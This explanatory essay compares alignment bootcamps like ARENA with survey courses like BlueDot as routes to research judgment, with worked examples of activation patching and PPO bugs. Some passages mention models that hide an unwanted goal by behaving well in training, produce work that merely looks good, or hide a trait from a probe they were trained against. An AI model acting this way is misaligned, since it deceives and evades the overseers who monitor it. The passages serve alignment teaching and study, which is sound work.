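# Hands-on bootcamps and reading-based survey courses as ways to form judgment about AI alignment research

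## Research judgment and the two kinds of course

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to tell when they do not. Many people who enter the field trained for something else, and many first take one of two kinds of course. In a hands-on bootcamp, participants work full time for some weeks, mainly writing code that reproduces known methods and results. In a survey course, participants read about many lines of research and discuss them in small groups, usually alongside a job or a degree.

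Graduates of either then have to decide what to work on, which means choosing among agendas. An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own view of the problem and its own methods. A handful of agendas and methods come up in nearly every course:

- Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.
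- Reinforcement learning is a way of training in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. It is a general machine-learning method, but a good deal of alignment work studies it or tries to fix it.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward from people. Raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the reward.
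- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, or of what it tends to do when it has the chance.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that a person cannot check unaided. In one proposal, debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges.
- AI control is work on safeguards that should hold even if a model is acting against the people who run it.

In early 2022, one survey course assigned readings in the same week on circuits inside neural networks and on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents in their environments. Researchers disagree about the value of each. Someone who expects trouble from networks that nobody can understand has reason to favour the study of circuits, while someone who thinks the field lacks even the concepts to describe a goal-directed machine has reason to favour the theory. Experiments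 cannot yet settle the disagreement, because much of the work is meant for systems more capable than those available for study.

The disagreement extends to strategy. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs survey courses online, interviewed more than 50 experts when it redesigned its teaching in 2025. According to its *Course portfolio vision*, people who worried most about bad actors leaned towards government control over the training and release of AI, while those who worried most about concentrated power leaned towards decentralised training and a society better able to absorb harm.

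So a newcomer cannot look up the answer. They can defer to someone they trust or try to form an inside view, which is a view based on arguments they can reconstruct themselves. Forming a good inside view takes judgment.

### What research judgment is

Research judgment is the ability to make good research decisions when no rule gives the answer. Researchers more often call it research taste, a name that makes it sound innate. Talent probably plays some part, but much of this judgment can be learned.

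A researcher makes these decisions throughout a project. They start by picking a problem. A few weeks in, they get an unexpected result and must guess whether it is a discovery or a bug. When they have time for only one more experiment, they want the one that will distinguish between two explanations, which may not be the easiest to run. At the end, they must work out which claim their messy findings support and what a reader would need to see before believing it.

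Research decisions draw partly on intuition, the quick sense that an idea is promising or that a result looks too neat. Intuition grows slowly, as a researcher sees how many ideas and results turn out. Researchers also use a conceptual framework, which is explicit knowledge of how the objects of study work. In interpretability, this includes how a transformer (the network design behind current language models) carries information from layer to layer, which techniques exist, and what each can and cannot show. This knowledge lets a researcher explain why a plan ought to fail, and sometimes overrule a hunch. A researcher also needs to know which problems in the field matter, what people have already tried, and what would count as new.

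Research goes badly much of the time, and few people would get through the bad stretches without some stubborn belief in a direction. But people tend to develop this conviction well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it. The usual remedy is to write down a prediction, run the project, and honestly compare the result with the prediction.

A person can get a fair amount of the framework and the picture of the field from papers and conversation, but needs to see many research outcomes to develop intuition. Much of the disagreement over courses is about which of these ingredients a beginner lacks most.

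Other definitions are narrower. *Research Taste*, an entry on the forum LessWrong by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a note he labelled as rough, defined taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He argued that taste is hard to develop because testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Most of his exercises give researchers feedback on more ideas in ways that take less time and effort but are noisier, such as asking a mentor to rate the ideas.

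Olah also warned against trying to pick the perfect problem before starting hands-on work. He wrote that taste needs both theoretical knowledge and what he called research intimacy, the familiarity that comes from working in an area. He thought the people around a researcher strongly influence their taste, and he advised readers to state the strongest version of a rival school's view and to ask where their own community might be wrong. A beginner following this advice would need some of what each kind of course provides.

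The comparison depends on how judgment is defined. A few weeks of experiments can exercise much of it if it covers every open-ended decision in a project. But if judgment means choosing good problems, a few weeks of any training will give very little direct feedback on it.

### Tactical and strategic judgment

The broad definition of research judgment can usefully be split by how long a person waits to find out whether they decided well. Tactical judgment is used within a project, such as to choose which experiment to run or decide whether to trust a result, and feedback on it comes in minutes to days. Strategic judgment is used to choose problems and directions, and feedback on it takes months or years.

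Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, and it separates true statements from false ones 95 per cent of the time. The probe may be tracking truth, or it may only be detecting the word "not", which happens to be more common in the false statements. The researcher uses tactical judgment in suspecting the word and testing the probe on new sentences without it, which gives an answer the same afternoon.

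A researcher makes a strategic decision when choosing whether to spend the next two years on probes, since evaluations or control might matter more. The researcher may find out after a year that other groups have taken up the work, or after three years that nobody has. Even then, it is hard to tell whether the choice was right. A good direction can fail through poor execution, and a bad one can do well for a while because it is fashionable.

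A five-week bootcamp has 25 working days, enough for dozens of small experiments with same-day results. But neither a bootcamp nor a 30-hour reading course lasts long enough for participants to learn whether a research direction they chose deserved years of work.

The boundary between tactical and strategic judgment is not sharp. Deciding to give up on a line of experiments after two weeks, for example, involves some of each. A better grasp of how models work ought to improve both. How much practice at one helps with the other is an empirical question. Education researchers call this transfer, the use of something learned on one kind of task in a different kind of task. Most of the practice in a bootcamp is tactical. If little of it transfers, participants leave as better experimenters with no better idea of which experiments are worth running. Survey courses deal with strategic questions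 directly, but participants read arguments about research agendas and see few outcomes, so they can learn to describe the field fluently without ever having had a result of their own fail to hold up.

### The survey course and the bootcamp

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a current example of the survey course. It takes 30 hours, spread over six weeks or, in an intensive version, six days. For each session, participants do two to three hours of reading and writing, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with a facilitator. The course covers alignment and RLHF, mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, control and scalable oversight. BlueDot tells researchers who apply that they will get an overview of the field and work out which problems they are best placed to take on. Some survey courses require less work. In the summer of 2026, MAIA, a student group at MIT, ran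 *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group with no work outside the weekly meetings.

The main bootcamp today is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, or ARENA, in London. Participants spend most of their days programming in pairs. In a typical exercise, they reimplement a known method or result in their own code, often with tests and hints supplied. ARENA's eighth run opened with an optional week on neural network fundamentals. In the interpretability week, participants built transformers and replicated results from well-known papers, and in the reinforcement-learning week they implemented standard algorithms and RLHF. In the evaluations week that followed, they designed tests for language models and for agents. Participants spent the last week on a short capstone project of their own.

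The two kinds of course differ in their proportions of reading and practical work. Bootcamp participants do some reading, and ARENA brought in at least two guest speakers every week after the first. BlueDot Impact offers a separate 30-hour project course with weekly mentoring, and recommends taking its survey course first. The larger difference may be in hours. O'Rourke and McDougall, who reported on ARENA's 2023 run, wanted participants to spend at least 240 hours on the programme, eight times the length of BlueDot's survey course. If bootcamp graduates turned out to judge research better, the extra 210 hours might explain it just as well as the coding.

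### How the courses developed

The survey course came first. Jamie Bernardi, one of BlueDot's founders, recalled in Johnian, a magazine of St John's College, Cambridge, that it had taken four years to reach the forefront of the field and that newcomers badly needed a faster way in. In 2021 Bernardi began running courses, which BlueDot Impact's *About us* describes as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. These grew into AGI Safety Fundamentals, and by the end of that year a single round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

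The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) followed within months. Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, planned three weeks in Berkeley from 3 to 22 January 2022 to bring people interested in alignment up to date with modern machine-learning engineering. The organisers expected to invite about 20 people. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* puts the final number at 28 and announces about 40 places for the next round, which ran in August 2022. Redwood Research lists no later round and has no plans for one.

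ARENA took over the format. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy was supporting it by February 2023, and its second run lasted from 22 May to 30 June of that year. In its call for applicants, ARENA compared itself to MLAB but said it would have more time for depth and open-ended projects. O'Rourke and McDougall list the MLAB curriculum among their sources. The 2023 programme included a four-day chapter on the engineering of large training runs. By 2026, ARENA had dropped that chapter and devoted a week to evaluations. The eighth run took place from 25 May to 26 June 2026, and ARENA scheduled a ninth for 5 October to 6 November.

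The Cambridge team founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. According to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the first round under the new name ran from February to April 2023, with eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week capstone, at around four hours a week. A shorter successor, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, had its final round in February 2025. BlueDot then rebuilt its courses because it had concluded from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, that progress had sped up and that its teaching covered too little. By February 2026 it was running four courses: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. BlueDot operates at a very different scale from a bootcamp, counting more than 10,000 people trained across all its subjects, while 26 people finished ARENA's eighth run.

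### What it would mean for one course to do better

The question is which kind of course makes people better at telling promising research from unpromising research, which is separate from which one gets them hired. An employer may hire a bootcamp graduate for writing good code, then assign them a research direction someone else chose. Another person might judge research agendas well but find no job because they lack engineering skill. Hiring also reflects who was admitted to the course. ARENA, for example, chose its eighth group from 571 applicants using a coding test and interviews.

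The organisers' stated aims only partly concern research judgment. ARENA now judges itself on the quality of its intake, machine-learning skills, ties to the safety community and careers. Its 2023 goals, set by O'Rourke and McDougall, included improving participants' inside views, separately from skills and careers. They hoped participants would use their projects to test whether ideas about alignment held up in practice, but admitted that success was hard to measure because there is no "correct" belief to compare people with. Among the survey courses, BlueDot Impact says that jobs on safety teams call for "strategic clarity about which safety problems matter most" and that its course builds this clarity.

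The difficulty O'Rourke and McDougall raise is real, but it affects strategic judgment more than tactical judgment. Anyone can test tactical judgment by giving two people the same flawed experiment and seeing who finds the flaw. To test strategic judgment, one could ask them to rank ten research proposals and check the rankings three years later, but the field may still not agree on which proposals were good. One also cannot tell from a ranking whether a person reasoned their way to it or copied it from a teacher. The difference should show when circumstances change, because a person with an inside view can reconstruct the argument for an agenda and so knows which new result ought to make them drop it.

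## The case for practice first

A person has to understand how results in a research agenda are produced to know which result would justify abandoning it. People who favour bootcamps think the quickest way to learn this is to produce a few results, starting by replicating existing ones.

### What participants do

MLAB participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, five or six days a week, plus daily lectures and readings. Redwood Research looked for strong programmers with about a year of university mathematics and warned them that not everyone would finish the material. Before the course, participants practised array programming in PyTorch, the Python library in which most researchers write neural networks. In the first week they wrote a renderer, which turns a description of a scene into a picture. They then built the image-recognition network ResNet layer by layer and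 loaded trained weights into it. Loading the weights was a strict test of their code, because a mistake in almost any layer leaves a network that no longer recognises pictures. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* describes the plan for the rest of the first run, in which participants would build a transformer from scratch and then train transformers on several tasks, with an optional fourth week for capstones.

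Redwood's Buck Shlegeris told applicants he believed that people learn much faster by starting with small pieces than by reading papers or trying to replicate a whole paper at once, because they get feedback much faster. He acknowledged that the choice of method also reflected some of his slightly unusual views about machine-learning research.

Someone who replicates a whole paper may work for weeks before they have a result to compare with the published one. If their result is too low, the cause could be their data, their network, their training settings or the paper itself. Someone who writes a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, can compare its output with a reference version within the hour, and has perhaps twenty lines of code to search if the outputs differ. Someone who only reads has neither check, so they can misunderstand a paper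 without noticing.

A day at ARENA starts with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises in pairs and call a teaching assistant over Slack when they get stuck. At the end of each day they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to match them with partners they work well with. The taught weeks of the eighth run included:

- Fundamentals: backpropagation, optimisers and image-recognition networks, with a day on building the language model GPT-2 from scratch.
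- Interpretability: linear probes, induction heads (components that continue a repeated pattern), sparse autoencoders (which split a model's internal activity into many separate features) and attribution graphs (which trace how features affect one another). A new chapter on alignment science went beyond interpretability.
- Reinforcement learning: besides RLHF, a newer method in which a program checks the model's answer and no model of human preferences is needed.
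- Evaluations: working out what harm a model might do, generating test questions with a language model, running the tests, and building agents, with some new material on AI control.

Participants could do a self-contained piece of research in a hackathon as well as in the capstone. The pace was fast. Some participants thought that they and others had got only about halfway through the interpretability material, and several found the lectures rushed.

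### Activation patching, step by step

Applicants to ARENA can look at one exercise in advance, a replication of research on indirect object identification. The task is to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "Mary" a probability of 68.3 per cent and "John" 2.3 per cent. The learner has to find out which parts of the network produce that preference, and does so by activation patching:

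1. Write two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above. In the corrupted prompt, "Mary gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John".
2. Choose a measure. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.
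3. Run the clean prompt and save the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer.
4. Run the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value. A common choice is the output of a single attention head, one of the twelve units that work side by side in each attention layer of GPT-2 Small.
5. See how far the logit difference moves back towards its clean value.

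The usual score is a fraction of the full distance:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For the probabilities above, the clean logit difference is the natural logarithm of 68.3/2.3, or about 3.4. Suppose the corrupted prompt gives a logit difference of −3.0, and patching one head raises it to 1.8. The score is (1.8 + 3.0) / (3.4 + 3.0) = 0.75, so patching that head alone restores three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean values. If patching another head raises the logit difference only to −2.7, that head scores about 0.05.

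A learner can patch each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads in turn and see all the scores on a heat map within minutes. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that runs in a browser, covers much of the same analysis, so a learner can do this without joining a bootcamp. Most of the scores are close to zero and a few stand out, which can lead a learner to conclude too quickly that those few heads are how the model does the task.

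A learner who keeps experimenting finds out why that would be premature. Only parts of the network that behave differently on the two prompts get a nonzero score. Both prompts should be completed with a name, so a head that raises the probability of names in general behaves the same on both and scores zero, even if it is necessary.

The direction of patching also affects which heads a learner finds. Suppose the model gets the answer right only if two heads both have their clean values. Patching one clean head at a time into the corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, so the learner misses both. Patching one corrupted head at a time into the clean run breaks the answer and reveals them. If either head is enough on its own, the results reverse. GPT-2 Small also has backup heads that partly take over when a researcher disables the main ones, so disabling an important head can do surprisingly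 little damage. And an average over many prompts can look right because errors on individual prompts cancel out.

Even a thorough analysis explains only one model. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda counts 26 attention heads in the circuit that the original researchers found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of the task and found that a single layer with two heads could solve it. The symbolic version is much simpler than English sentences, but the contrast suggests that much of the larger circuit may reflect how GPT-2 Small happened to learn the task rather than what the task requires.

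### PPO and its silent bugs

In reinforcement learning, a program with a serious bug often runs to the end and even improves a little. ARENA participants run into this when they write proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that developers have often used for RLHF. A common first test is CartPole, in which a simulated cart has to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every time step until the pole falls.

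The policy is the network that gives each possible action a probability. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and estimates the advantage, A, of each action, which is how much better things went than expected from that situation. A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation. PPO then trains on the same batch several times. This makes good use of the experience, but with every pass the policy drifts further from the one that collected it, and the estimates become less reliable. To limit the drift, PPO keeps track of r, the action's new probability divided by its old one. In the form given in the documentation of ObjectRL, a reinforcement-learning library, it maximises:

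average of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. A common value for ε is 0.2.

PPO's clip removes the incentive to push an action's probability further in a direction that already looks good, but it does not keep r within bounds. Suppose an action turned out well, with A = 1, and training has already raised its probability by half, so that r = 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. PPO takes the smaller, 1.2, which stays the same if r goes any higher, so this action gives no reason to push further. Now suppose another action turned out badly, with A = −1, and its r has reached 1.5 as a side effect of other updates. The terms are now −1.5 and −1.2. PPO takes −1.5, the unclipped term, so training still pushes the probability back down.

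Learners can understand all this and still write a program that does something else. Some typical bugs:

- Ignoring the end of an episode. When the pole falls, nothing follows, so the last step is worth only its reward of 1. Code that leaves this out adds the value of the next entry in the batch, which is the start of a new episode. Say the critic valued the last situation at 5 and values a new start at 50, and that the algorithm counts future reward at 99 per cent. The advantage from that step should be 1 − 5 = −4. The faulty code gives 1 + 0.99 × 50 − 5 = 45.5, and the agent learns that dropping the pole was an excellent move.
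- Comparing the policy with itself. If the code recomputes the "old" probabilities with the updated network, r is always 1 and the clip never acts. What remains is a cruder algorithm that can still learn CartPole, so the learner may notice nothing until a harder task.
- Mismatched arrays. If the critic's predictions form a column of N numbers and the targets form a row, PyTorch subtracts every target from every prediction and returns a table of N × N differences, with no error message. The critic then does best by predicting the same average value for every situation.

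The learner sees a reward curve that flattens too early and has to decide whether the cause is a bug, a badly chosen setting or an unlucky random start. They can narrow this down by predicting a value and checking it. Before the first update on a batch, the probability ratio r should equal 1 for every sample; after a few updates some should differ, and printing them takes a minute. In a toy environment that lasts one step and always gives a reward of 1, the critic's output should settle at 1. An afternoon of this gives the learner several chances to exercise tactical judgment and make mistakes.

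### Why advocates say to start early

The same reasoning can apply outside a bootcamp. *Neel Nanda's MATS Training Program* sets out three weeks of part-time preparation for newcomers Nanda was training through MATS, a programme that places people with research mentors. He recommended spending half the time writing code, partly in pairs, and a third on papers and discussion groups. By September 2025, he was telling newcomers to spend at most a month on the bare minimum and to learn everything else by doing research. The minimum included writing a simple transformer and knowing a few techniques, such as activation patching and linear probes, well enough to code them on a small model.

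The next step in his plan is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days, with at least an hour after each to work out what went wrong. A newcomer should move to longer projects only after that, working in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they should drop the project by default and continue only if it looks really promising.

He particularly wanted to prevent a mistake common among academically minded people, who spend months reading every paper they can find before writing any code. People have little idea which of a hundred papers they need until a project shows them which gaps in their knowledge matter. They can then go back and read to fill those gaps.

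The stages are ordered by how quickly a learner gets feedback on each skill. On this view, beginners should practise tactical skills, which get fast feedback, and avoid relying on slower, strategic ones, for example by getting a problem from a mentor or making a small extension to a published paper. Research taste can wait because it will be easier to learn once they have the other skills. This order assumes that learning to run experiments well helps people choose them later.

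### What practice can reveal

The case for practice includes distinct claims that each need their own evidence. The easiest to accept is that practice exposes false understanding. Someone can follow every sentence about the clip in PPO and still wrongly believe that it keeps the probability ratio within bounds. They will probably go on believing this until they print the ratios.

Some alignment researchers call this "touching reality", meaning testing an idea against something other than one's own opinion that could show it to be wrong. Writing code doesn't guarantee this, since a person can write a lot of it without testing any belief. A theorist can do it without code, by stating an idea precisely enough to prove surprising theorems about it. The principle supports bootcamps to the extent that their exercises surprise people, and only for the beliefs those exercises test. Replicating a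 circuit in GPT-2 Small, for example, does not test the belief that studying circuits will make much larger models safe.

The advice to get hands-on experience was also a response to the state of the field in 2022, when many newcomers to alignment had read more forum posts than machine-learning papers and were planning ambitious projects around ideas they had just learned. By the end of 2024, much more of the field's work was experimental, and fewer people needed that advice. Researchers who come from universities and industry, by contrast, tend to run experiments readily but are slow to understand in detail why a method works.

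Practice is also supposed to teach people how much to trust published results. Machine-learning papers often claim more than their results support, and methods can depend on choices that a reader would not guess from the equations. According to the online notes *PPO Implementation*, an agent does clearly better in simple environments when the policy and the critic are separate networks than when they share one, even though the clipped objective is the same in both cases. Trochim, in *Implementing an RL algorithm (PPO) from a whitepaper*, found that the maintainers of one set of test environments from the original paper had retired it and that the link to the suggested replacement was dead.

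Misplaced trust in papers can waste months of work. Around 2017, researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley tried to build a system that would choose which questions to ask people about their values. They used Bayesian neural networks, which attach a measure of uncertainty to their predictions, because well-known professors had recently reported impressive results with them. After several months, the project had produced no useful results. Later, an engineer there found that many of the algorithms, including the team's, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. The team could have run such a test at the start. Nobody wrote up the engineer's result and the code seems to be lost, so this account relies on one participant's memory, but it is plausible.

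Bootcamp exercises are a poor way to learn how far to trust papers, however. Curriculum writers choose results that replicate, so a participant who reproduces ten of them might leave with too much faith in the literature. The exercises also use small models, and in deep learning an improvement on a toy problem often disappears on a realistic one. Participants are more likely to learn how much trust papers deserve by trying to replicate a result that nobody has prepared for them.

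The last argument for practice is that it tests personal fit. Hardly anyone can tell from reading about debugging whether they would mind doing it for years, and a weekend on a small project is a quick way to find out. ARENA sees its programme partly as such a test and considers it equally useful when participants discover that the work is not for them. Practice probably does help people decide whether to do the research, which is valuable to them, but someone can love looking for circuits without being any better able to judge whether circuits matter.

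### Exercises with known answers

The people who write a bootcamp exercise make most of its research decisions, including the question, the model and the measure, and they know that the method works. ARENA's notebooks and solutions are all public, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*. In one exercise leading up to PPO, OpenAI's introductory course runs the learner's code and a known correct version on random inputs and compares the outputs. Feedback can come this quickly because somebody already has the answer. A researcher with a new question has nothing to compare against. A learner could become very good at spotting errors in their code without getting any better at noticing that a question is not worth asking.

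ARENA's evaluations week gives some support to this objection. Participants design their own tests that week. In the eighth run, they often felt that the exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether they were on track than those of earlier weeks. Some asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. Telling the two apart takes research judgment, which no automatic check can supply. Participants also thought the exercises were less polished, which may have contributed to the problem, but better exercises would not remove the difficulty entirely.

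Defenders of bootcamps can answer that the set exercises are only the first stage, and that capstones and small projects let participants make the choices the exercises leave out. In the capstone week of ARENA's ninth run, participants choose a paper related to the course and replicate its results, perhaps extending them. ARENA strongly encourages replication but will support other well-defined projects. It suggests, for example, applying the method from the indirect object exercise to a different circuit, or improving path patching, which traces the effect of one component on another along a chosen route. Participants have to decide what is feasible in five days, which results to believe and when to give up. The teaching assistants can advise, but they have no solution to hand out for an extension or a new project.

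The reply works well for tactical judgment but less well for strategic judgment, because the capstone builds on methods the course has just taught. Choosing between two circuits to study is not much like choosing between studying circuits and working on scalable oversight. A series of small projects does somewhat better. A person could finish three to fifteen of them in three working weeks, which may be enough to notice what kind of idea they tend to overrate.

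Nanda built a choice of this kind into his own programme, which followed the preparation with a two-week research sprint in pairs. When a newcomer asked him how long to spend comparing agendas before learning the basics of one, he answered that trying the basics is one of the best ways to explore, and that people learn more about whether the work suits them from a weekend project than from a lot of reading. But he said trying things out is less helpful if someone's main concern is how a line of research would make AI safer, and he thought it valuable for newcomers to understand the key recent papers in each subfield.

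## The case for surveying the field first

Newcomers need some idea of what interpretability and scalable oversight are for before they can judge whether one matters more than the other. They can't make that judgment from a weekend project alone, and advocates of survey courses think they should get this background before they specialise.

The first such course grew out of a more practical problem. Newcomers to a Cambridge reading group on technical safety papers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while the regulars had to keep explaining the same ideas. In 2020, the usual advice to a beginner was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, or to talk to researchers. But a beginner can't easily tell the important posts from the half-baked ones, and researchers don't have time to explain the basics to everyone. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student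 at Cambridge, helped design a course to prepare people for the group. The organisers moved it online during the pandemic, and about 230 people applied to the second round.

### What participants do

In a late 2022 version of the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Ngo set eight weeks of readings, starting with an optional week on machine learning. Participants spend the first half on the arguments that there is a problem. They read about why machine learning might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with mental skills as broad as a person's), how such a system might come to pursue goals nobody wanted, and how that could end in catastrophe. In the second half they study proposed solutions: learning from human feedback, breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check, interpretability, and the mathematical theory of agents, which shares a week with governance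 and careers. Four weeks later, they present a project of their own. Ngo did not try to teach programming, and he referred people who mainly wanted practical skills to other courses.

BlueDot Impact's current course has six units. According to *Unit 1*, participants start with the technical challenge, then study safer training methods, evaluations, interpretability, and ways to limit the harm an unsafe model could do. In the evaluations unit, they choose one of four companies and spend an hour on how it tests its models. In the last unit, they spend nearly two hours choosing what to focus on and another hour writing a one-pager.

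BlueDot's separate project course lets people who aren't comfortable coding write something instead. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* suggests a blog post reflecting on a past BlueDot course. A participant can therefore finish both courses without running an experiment.

At MIT in spring 2026, MAIA held weekly meetings in small sections led by teaching assistants and assigned no work outside them. Participants covered control and scalable oversight in one week and interpretability and evaluations in another, which left about half a meeting for each topic.

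| | AGI Safety Fundamentals, late 2022 | BlueDot, 2026 | MIT, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 6 weeks or 6 days | 8 weeks |
| Preparation | about 2 hours a week | 2–3 hours a unit | none |
| Discussion | 90 minutes a week | 2 hours a unit | one meeting a week |
| Group | 4–6 people and a facilitator | about 8 peers and a facilitator | small section with teaching assistants |
| Interpretability | one week | one unit | shares a week with evaluations |
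| Project | part of the course | separate course | none in the outline |

The 2022 course takes about 28 hours before the project, counting the optional week, close to BlueDot's 30. Other groups can run a survey course without designing their own. TAISI, a group in Toronto, took almost all of its fellowship curriculum from an earlier BlueDot course. One reading list, with any bias in what it covers, can therefore shape the views of many people who never applied to BlueDot.

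### A week on interpretability

The core readings in Ngo's interpretability week take about an hour and a half. They cover ways to visualise what single neurons respond to, an experiment that edits a fact stored in a language model, and a study of how the chess program AlphaZero came to represent human chess concepts. Participants spend longest on *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper in which Olah and colleagues claim that a network contains features, such as a detector for cars, and that the connections between features form circuits a person can understand. The car detector, for example, draws on detectors for wheels and windows. They also suggest that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

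For discussion, Ngo asks participants whether they believe this and how it might be false. A participant might point out that the examples come from an image network and may be unusually tidy. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and most of a network might not break down into parts that mean anything to a person. Someone can replicate a known circuit without having any of these doubts about the agenda's assumptions.

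Another reading compares studying a network to reverse engineering a computer program. Ngo asks what evidence would make participants find the comparison more or less convincing. They might reasonably answer that it would be more convincing if researchers could use a circuit to predict what a model does on unfamiliar inputs, and less convincing if their explanations kept leaving out most of what the model does. A participant who writes down an answer like this knows what to look for in the next paper.

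One of the week's two exercises addresses the route to impact. Suppose interpretability becomes good enough for developers to supervise a model's thoughts as well as its behaviour. If they then train the model to stop thinking in some undesirable way, the same thinking may instead spread across the network where their tools can't detect it. Participants choose a trait that researchers can already detect, then design an experiment to test whether this happens.

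One possible design uses a model that predicts whether a customer will return a product, partly from how angry their review sounds:

1. Train a probe to read the anger from the model's activations.
2. Train the model further, rewarding it for good predictions and penalising it whenever the probe succeeds.
3. Once the probe fails, train new and more powerful probes on the same activations.
4. Change only the anger in some reviews and see whether the predictions change.

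If the predictions still depend on the anger, the model still has the trait, even though the original probe no longer finds it. To work this out, a participant has to notice that a better detector may not make a model safer if developers also train the model against that detector. But the participant only has to design the experiment, so they may never learn what the model would have done.

Later courses put more weight on whether interpretability research is worthwhile at all. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, from an earlier course, participants read a long list of ways interpretability might reduce risk, then an essay against almost all of them. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, from the 2026 course, includes an interview with Nanda and an essay that calls the search for mechanistic explanations misguided. In MAIA's *Week 6*, participants aim to make the strongest case for and against relying on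 interpretability to detect deceptive AI. The week closes with Nanda's argument that interpretability will never do this reliably and should be one safeguard among several.

BlueDot ends its unit with a debate. *Necessary, not sufficient*, one participant's notes, describes a team assigned to argue that mechanistic interpretability will not lead to safe AI. The team made six arguments against relying on it alone but accepted that it is a useful diagnostic. A learner could patch all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small without encountering any such argument.

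### Comparing agendas

Advocates of surveying first argue that people cannot compare research agendas they have not encountered. BlueDot Impact aims its course partly at researchers who understand how models work but have not "mapped the safety landscape in enough detail" to know where they would have the most impact. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* describes how someone with a software engineering background and some prior reading on AI safety still found whole areas they had never seriously engaged with, including threat models and evaluations. The course's interpretability unit then changed what they were working on.

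People who skip this step may end up with whichever agenda their first course happened to teach. Someone who has implemented RLHF, for example, knows that it works and may reasonably want to improve it. They may not know that people have proposed other methods, such as debate, for tasks that are too hard for human raters. Ngo compared these methods with RLHF and similar techniques. He thought there were stronger arguments that they might work on much more capable systems, but that researchers had tested them less on existing problems. No technique yet had both advantages. Choosing between them means deciding how much to value present evidence over a good argument about the future, and a beginner who has seen only one of the methods won't realise there is a choice.

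The value of a research direction also depends on how AI is likely to go wrong. Three people could finish the same exercises on RLHF, write the same correct implementation of PPO, and still disagree about which research matters. One expects models to learn to produce work that merely looks good once tasks become too hard for people to judge, and so has reason to favour scalable oversight. Another expects a model to develop a goal of its own and hide it by behaving well in training. Better ratings alone would not help much, because such a model would already earn good ones, so this person has reason to favour interpretability or control. The third expects people to hand over more and more decisions to systems that work as intended, until people have little influence left, and may conclude that most technical research misses the problem.

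Experiments are relevant to this choice. In Ngo's week on how AI could end up with the wrong goals, participants read about agents that learned the wrong goal even though their designers had specified the reward correctly, and one exercise is to design a similar experiment. Such experiments can show that a failure is possible, and perhaps how easily it happens, but it is much harder to show experimentally which failure will matter most in systems that nobody has built. A newcomer therefore has to rely partly on argument, and a survey course gives them practice at that.

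In a session from BlueDot Impact's March 2024 course, participants vote on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and on predictions about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. According to BlueDot's *Template Session Plan*, they then spend ten minutes in pairs working out which underlying beliefs made them vote differently. Two people who disagree about interpretability may discover that their disagreement comes from different beliefs about whether future systems will resemble current ones.

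A theory of how AI goes wrong can also show someone that their own work is irrelevant. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* recommends writing down the path from one's work to a good outcome in detail, and being prepared to find that there isn't one. A researcher planning a probe to detect deception might describe which company would use it, on which model, at what point before release, and what the staff would do if it raised an alarm. If the company would release the model regardless, a more accurate probe won't help, and the researcher could discover this before writing any code.

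Finally, a survey course is cheap. Participants pay BlueDot nothing and can fit the five hours a week around a job. For the round that began in January 2022, the organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals paid each facilitator $1,000, which comes to about $170 to $250 per participant for groups of four to six.

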